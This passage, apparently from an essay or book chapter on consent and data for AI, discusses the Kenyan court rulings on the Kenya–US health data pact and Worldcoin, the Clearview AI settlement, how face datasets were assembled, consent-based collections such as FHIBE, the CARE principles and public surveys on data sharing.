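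On 19 December Justice E. C. Mwita suspended the entire agreement. At that stage Omtatah only had to show an arguable case and a real danger of harm. Mwita reasoned that a later victory would mean little if the government had already violated people's rights, because nobody can undo a violation. This is especially true of privacy, since people who have read a file can remember its contents even after a court orders them to delete it.

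Some of the people most affected wanted the agreement to go ahead. Kenya's doctors' union and groups representing people with HIV asked the court to let them join the case and to lift the freeze. According to the Kenyan newspaper Nation, the court let them join but refused to lift the freeze because the government had already filed notice of an appeal, which ended the court's power to review its own order.

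In April 2026 the consumer federation reached a settlement with the government and tried to withdraw its petition. Justice Patricia Nyaundi did not allow it, Radio Generation's *High Court blocks withdrawal of Kenya–US health data case* reports. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional-law organisation, had argued that the petition belonged to the public and that nobody could consent to a violation of the constitution. Nyaundi agreed that a private settlement could not end a public-interest case while the constitutional questions remained open.

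The Court of Appeal lifted the freeze on 12 May. On 8 June the Treasury's principal secretary, Chris Kiptoo, confirmed the five-year, $1.6 billion partnership (Kamau, 2026, *Kenya-US Health Cooperation Deal Worth Ksh 207 Billion Now Takes Effect*).

allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports the reasons the appeal judges gave in October. The judges concluded that stopping the programme could lead to patients' deaths, "an irreversible consequence". The government had said that about 1.4 million Kenyans relied on the affected services. The judges also worried that the US might redirect its funding before they could hear the appeal. They did not rule on privacy, and noted that no court had yet declared the agreement unconstitutional.

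Both courts tried to avoid irreversible harm but reached opposite results. Mwita gave priority to constitutional rights, and the Court of Appeal to patients' lives. An order like Mwamuye's, which let the supply of medicines continue but blocked the data sharing, would have protected both if the United States had accepted it. Zambia later obtained American money without the data terms, which suggests such an arrangement was at least possible.

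The High Court gave its final judgment on 8 December 2026. Nyaundi declared both the health agreement and the data-sharing agreement void with immediate effect, according to *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), a notice from the Kenyan health-rights organisation KELIN. The process that led to the agreements had breached Article 10 of the constitution, which requires public participation, transparency and accountability. Nyaundi rejected the government's argument that the agreement bound nobody, holding that it was binding although it was not a treaty, and that the executive could not commit Kenyans to it without meaningful public participation.

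The judgment appears to leave the privacy claims undecided. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) mentions only the flawed process as grounds for the ruling. Channel Africa's *Kenyan court declares $1.6 bln US health pact unconstitutional* adds that the data-sharing agreement violated the constitution. That could sound like a ruling on privacy, but KELIN says the court ruled against both agreements because of the process. The court had not released the full text when KELIN published its notice, so the judgment may contain findings on privacy that the first reports missed.

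If the process was the only problem, the government could consult the public and sign the same terms again. Public participation requires officials to inform people and listen to them, but it doesn't normally give the public a veto. It is therefore weaker than a collective decision, and it doesn't require individual patients' consent.

Munga and Mosero raise legal problems that consultation alone would not solve. Kenya's Digital Health Act of 2023 requires health data to stay in the country, with narrow exceptions such as patients who travel abroad for treatment, and routine sharing with the US government does not seem to qualify. Kenya's data-protection rules also require reciprocal safeguards for transfers abroad, and they find few in the agreement. If they are right, the executive lacked legal authority for some of the sharing, and either parliament would have to change the law or the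 government would have to change the agreement's terms.

The first reports mention no appeal, but one seems likely because the attorney general and the data-protection regulator had asked Nyaundi to suspend the judgment for 30 days, which she refused to do. The Court of Appeal could then face the same dilemma as in October, though this time a judge has found the agreement unconstitutional. The first reports also don't mention whether the United States must delete any data it received during the six months the agreement operated.

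### Iris scans in return for tokens

Kenya's courts have gone further against a company that collected data directly. Worldcoin photographed people's irises and faces with a device called the Orb and gave them cryptocurrency tokens, worth about $50 in Kenya in mid-2023. It scanned around 300,000 Kenyans, according to Munga and Mosero. Its stated aim was to give every person digital proof that they were a unique human. Reporters at MIT Technology Review found in 2022 that the company was also using images from its early recruits to train its iris-recognition software, so each of those people had traded data that was used to build AI.

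In May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya ruled in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) that the companies behind Worldcoin had collected people's data unlawfully. She found that they had started scanning without registering, had not properly assessed the privacy risks, and had continued after the regulator told them to restrict their processing. She also found that people's consent was not free, specific or informed.

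Payment was only one reason for that last finding. The companies also gave vague explanations, and Orb operators often installed the app and accepted its terms on users' behalf. People who have not seen the terms cannot give informed consent, whether or not they are paid. Paying for data does not always invalidate consent, since researchers regularly pay volunteers for their time. But the size of the payment matters when people are poor, and a token whose price might rise is an odd form of compensation for a few minutes' work.

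If a large payment can make a person's agreement less than free, a similar doubt arises when one state offers HIV drugs to another that has just lost its funding. But a government can employ lawyers and negotiate, as Zambia did, while a person in a queue can only accept or leave.

Aburili ordered Worldcoin to delete the data within seven days under the regulator's supervision, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*. The regulator confirmed the deletion only in January 2026, eight months later, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). By then, Worldcoin had expressed interest in resuming work in Kenya. The Katiba Institute, which brought the case, says the order bars Worldcoin from collecting biometrics without a proper privacy assessment or with consent induced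 by cryptocurrency.

A deletion order can also cover the models trained on the images. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection regulator, found that Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without properly asking them, and required the company to delete the models as well as the pictures. Deleting the models is a much stronger remedy than deleting only the pictures, because a company that expects to lose its model has less reason to take data without permission. The remedy would be hard to use against a model trained mostly on other people's lawfully obtained data, since deleting the model would also discard what their data contributed.

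### Clearview AI and the people in its gallery

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of face images from social media and other websites without asking or paying anyone. Police pay to search the resulting gallery.

An Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before collecting someone's face geometry. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under that law, and in 2022 the company agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States and to stop serving Illinois police for five years. Other plaintiffs, representing people across the country, sought money. Clearview could not afford a conventional payout, so the lawyers negotiated a share of the company instead.

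A federal judge, Sharon Johnson Coleman, approved the deal in March 2025. The people affected receive an interest worth 23% of the company, which was valued at $225 million in January 2024, so the stake was worth

0.23 × $225 million = $51.75 million

They receive money if Clearview goes public, is sold or is wound up. An official acting for them could instead sell the stake, or demand 17% of the company's revenue over a limited period. Before lawyers' fees, each person would get about $52 if a million people filed equal claims, or about $5 if ten million did. Actual payments vary by state, and people from Illinois get a larger share.

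The settlement resembles the profit share that some African negotiators want for their countries' data. The stake is worth more if Clearview sells more searches, so people who objected to being in the gallery now benefit financially when more police forces use it, but the settlement gives them no control over who runs searches or why. More than twenty state attorneys general objected, partly because it did not require Clearview to change its practices. Coleman still approved it, and the plaintiffs could easily have ended up with nothing if they had won at trial and bankrupted the company.

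European regulators fined Clearview and ordered it to delete the data. The Dutch data-protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, after France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million. Clearview has no office in the EU and says EU law does not apply to it, which makes the fines difficult to collect. In Britain, a tribunal cancelled a £7.5 million fine in 2023 because it thought the regulator lacked jurisdiction over a company serving foreign police. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back.

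These regulators could do little once the pictures were abroad, which matters for any country considering a data-for-AI exchange. Kenya got Worldcoin's data deleted partly because the company had agents in Kenya and wanted to return. A supplier with no further business in a country has neither of these reasons to comply.

### Where face collections came from

Much of the face data used in research and testing came from people who were never asked for consent. In *About Face* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Genevieve Fried surveyed 133 face datasets assembled between 1976 and 2019, containing 145 million images of more than 17 million people. Early researchers photographed volunteers in a studio. As models needed more data, researchers began collecting images from the web and gradually stopped asking for consent.

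In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, one of the largest collections of face pictures, with about 10 million images of some 100,000 people. They were supposedly celebrities, but the artist and researcher Adam Harvey showed that they included journalists and critics of surveillance. Microsoft withdrew the dataset in 2019. Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined about 1,000 papers that cited three such datasets and found that researchers kept using copies and modified versions after the originals were gone. Withdrawing a dataset therefore does little to protect people whose pictures have already spread.

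IBM's 2019 dataset Diversity in Faces is closer to the bargain that CloudWalk's critics describe. IBM took nearly a million photographs from Flickr to help researchers make face recognition fairer across groups. The photographers had posted them under licences that permitted reuse, but those licences cover only the photographers' copyright, and the people in the pictures had not consented.

In 2019 Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont reported in Slate that NIST's test material included images of child sexual abuse, photos of visa applicants, and photos of people who had been arrested and had since died. NIST replied that other agencies had collected the pictures for their own work. There is a reason for each use; investigators, for example, want software that can identify abused children. But the people pictured had little or no chance to refuse.

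NIST's evidence that software confuses Nigerian and Somali women far more often than Polish men comes from those same images, which were taken without consent. Excluding all such images would have meant losing the best measurement of this harm.

In an audit published in 2025, Rachel Hong and colleagues examined CommonPool, a web-scale collection of 12.8 billion image links with captions for training general AI models. In a 0.1% sample, they found passports, driving licences, credit cards and job applications belonging to real people. The collection's makers had used software to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimated that it had missed about 102 million. Website owners can post instructions asking software not to copy their pages, and many more have done so since 2023. These instructions reflect the site owner's wishes, and the owner may have no connection to the people shown on the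 site.

### Collections that start with consent

Some companies get permission before collecting images of people's faces. Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025. Its participants agreed to specific uses, were paid and can withdraw. They also described their own ancestry and pronouns, so researchers don't need software to guess them. The table compares FHIBE with earlier collections.

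| Collection | People | Size | How they came to be in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M (Microsoft, 2016) | about 100,000 | 10 million images | Microsoft copied their pictures from the web |
| Diversity in Faces (IBM, 2019) | unknown | about 1 million images | Photographers had posted them on Flickr |
| Casual Conversations v2 (Meta, 2023) | 5,567 | 26,467 videos | Paid volunteers in seven countries, none of them in Africa |
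| FHIBE (Sony, 2025) | 1,981 | 10,318 images | Paid volunteers from 81 countries and territories, who can withdraw |

FHIBE has about a thousandth as many images as MS-Celeb-1M. Asking people, paying them and checking their pictures costs much more per image than copying from the web, so Sony designed FHIBE for testing. Its licence generally forbids training models on the images, except to build tools that reduce bias.

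FHIBE is also too small to measure false matches country by country. If its 1,981 people were spread evenly, each country would have about 24, who form 276 pairs. Even if software falsely matched people from one country at the high rate of 200 in 100,000 pairs, a test on 276 pairs would find no false match more than half the time. So a government that wants to test imported software on its own people needs a collection about the size of FHIBE, collected entirely within its own country.

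The right to withdraw is also limited in practice. Sony can remove someone's pictures from the copy it distributes, but it relies on researchers who have already downloaded them to do the same. Even this partial removal would be difficult in a trade of a whole population database, because the supplier would have to find one person's images across several training sets and then decide what to do about the models trained on them.

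### Collective control and the CARE principles

Consent forms do not help a community decide about findings or models that affect all its members. Indigenous researchers and organisations developed the CARE principles to help communities make these decisions, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the principles in 2019. The CARE principles complement the earlier FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data easy to find and reuse, but also make it easier to take without a community's agreement.

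CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Collective benefit means that a community should gain from uses of its data. Authority to control means that its own institutions should decide who uses the data and on what terms. Responsibility means that those who use the data must show how they support the community's self-determination, for instance by training its members to work with the data. Ethics means that people's rights and wellbeing come first throughout the data's life, so a use that was acceptable at the start may have to stop later.

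Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, shows how this can work for AI. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading sentences. In ten days, about 2,500 people provided more than 300 hours of speech, which Te Hiku used to build its own speech recogniser. It licenses its data under the principle of guardianship, which requires projects to benefit Māori, and has refused to sell the recordings to outside companies. The project does well on the five questions about whom a model works for, because the broadcaster chose the objective and holds the model, and the community receives the output.

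The community could not stop others from collecting recordings of its language elsewhere. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, on more than 1,300 hours of Māori audio gathered from the web. Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked permission, but it had no practical way to withdraw the recordings.

The principles do not settle who speaks for a community, and they have no legal force of their own. A tribe with a council can decide under its own rules. It is much less obvious which body could decide for everyone with dark skin, or for all Kenyans with HIV, when the state has its own reasons to agree. A community's consent also doesn't settle the individual's, because a member may not want their own face or blood used.

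### What people say about sharing their data

Surveys can suggest how a population would decide if asked for consent. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, surveyed 3,513 UK residents and reported in March 2025 that 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing people's data with private companies to train AI. Police use of face recognition concerned 39% of the public overall, compared with 57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents. These two groups also had the most false matches in British tests, and an overall majority in favour of some use can hide their greater concern.

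Who receives the data also matters to people in other countries. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,101 American adults in 2023 and found that 81% were concerned about how companies use their data and 71% about how the government does. Neither survey measured willingness to share data with a foreign government, which is what Kenyans and Zimbabweans would need to consider. People can also worry about a use of their records and still allow it in return for treatment.

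People's privacy choices can differ greatly from the preferences they state. In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker asked 3,108 students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of the students a free pizza. Those offered pizza were much more likely to give genuine addresses, however much they had said they cared about privacy. The result is especially relevant to population data because the students were giving away information about other people.

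In England, about a million patients opted out of sharing their medical records in one month in 2021, after news spread of a plan to collect data from family doctors. The government postponed the plan. In total, though, only about one patient in twenty had opted out. Some of the rest were content, but others had not heard of the plan or never got around to filling in the form, so the low opt-out rate is poor evidence that patients agreed.

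An experiment could measure more reliably how the recipient affects people's willingness to accept a health-data agreement. Researchers would describe the same agreement to three randomly assigned groups, telling one that the data goes to Kenya's health ministry, another that it goes to the US government, and the third that it goes to a company. With 1,000 people in each group, a drop in willingness from 60% to 50% would have a margin of error of about four points either way. The 60% would depend heavily on the wording and on whether people understood the offer. The drop would be more trustworthy because only the recipient would differ between groups.

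Even a well-made survey would not supply any of the three permissions. If 70% of Kenyans were willing to share their records, the other 30% would still have refused, and the government would still need a lawful basis for sharing theirs. A poll is also not a collective decision, since respondents have not debated the terms or seen the contract. Surveys are more useful before negotiations begin, when officials can still write the findings into the agreement. They might learn, for instance, that people would accept sharing with foreign doctors but not with companies.
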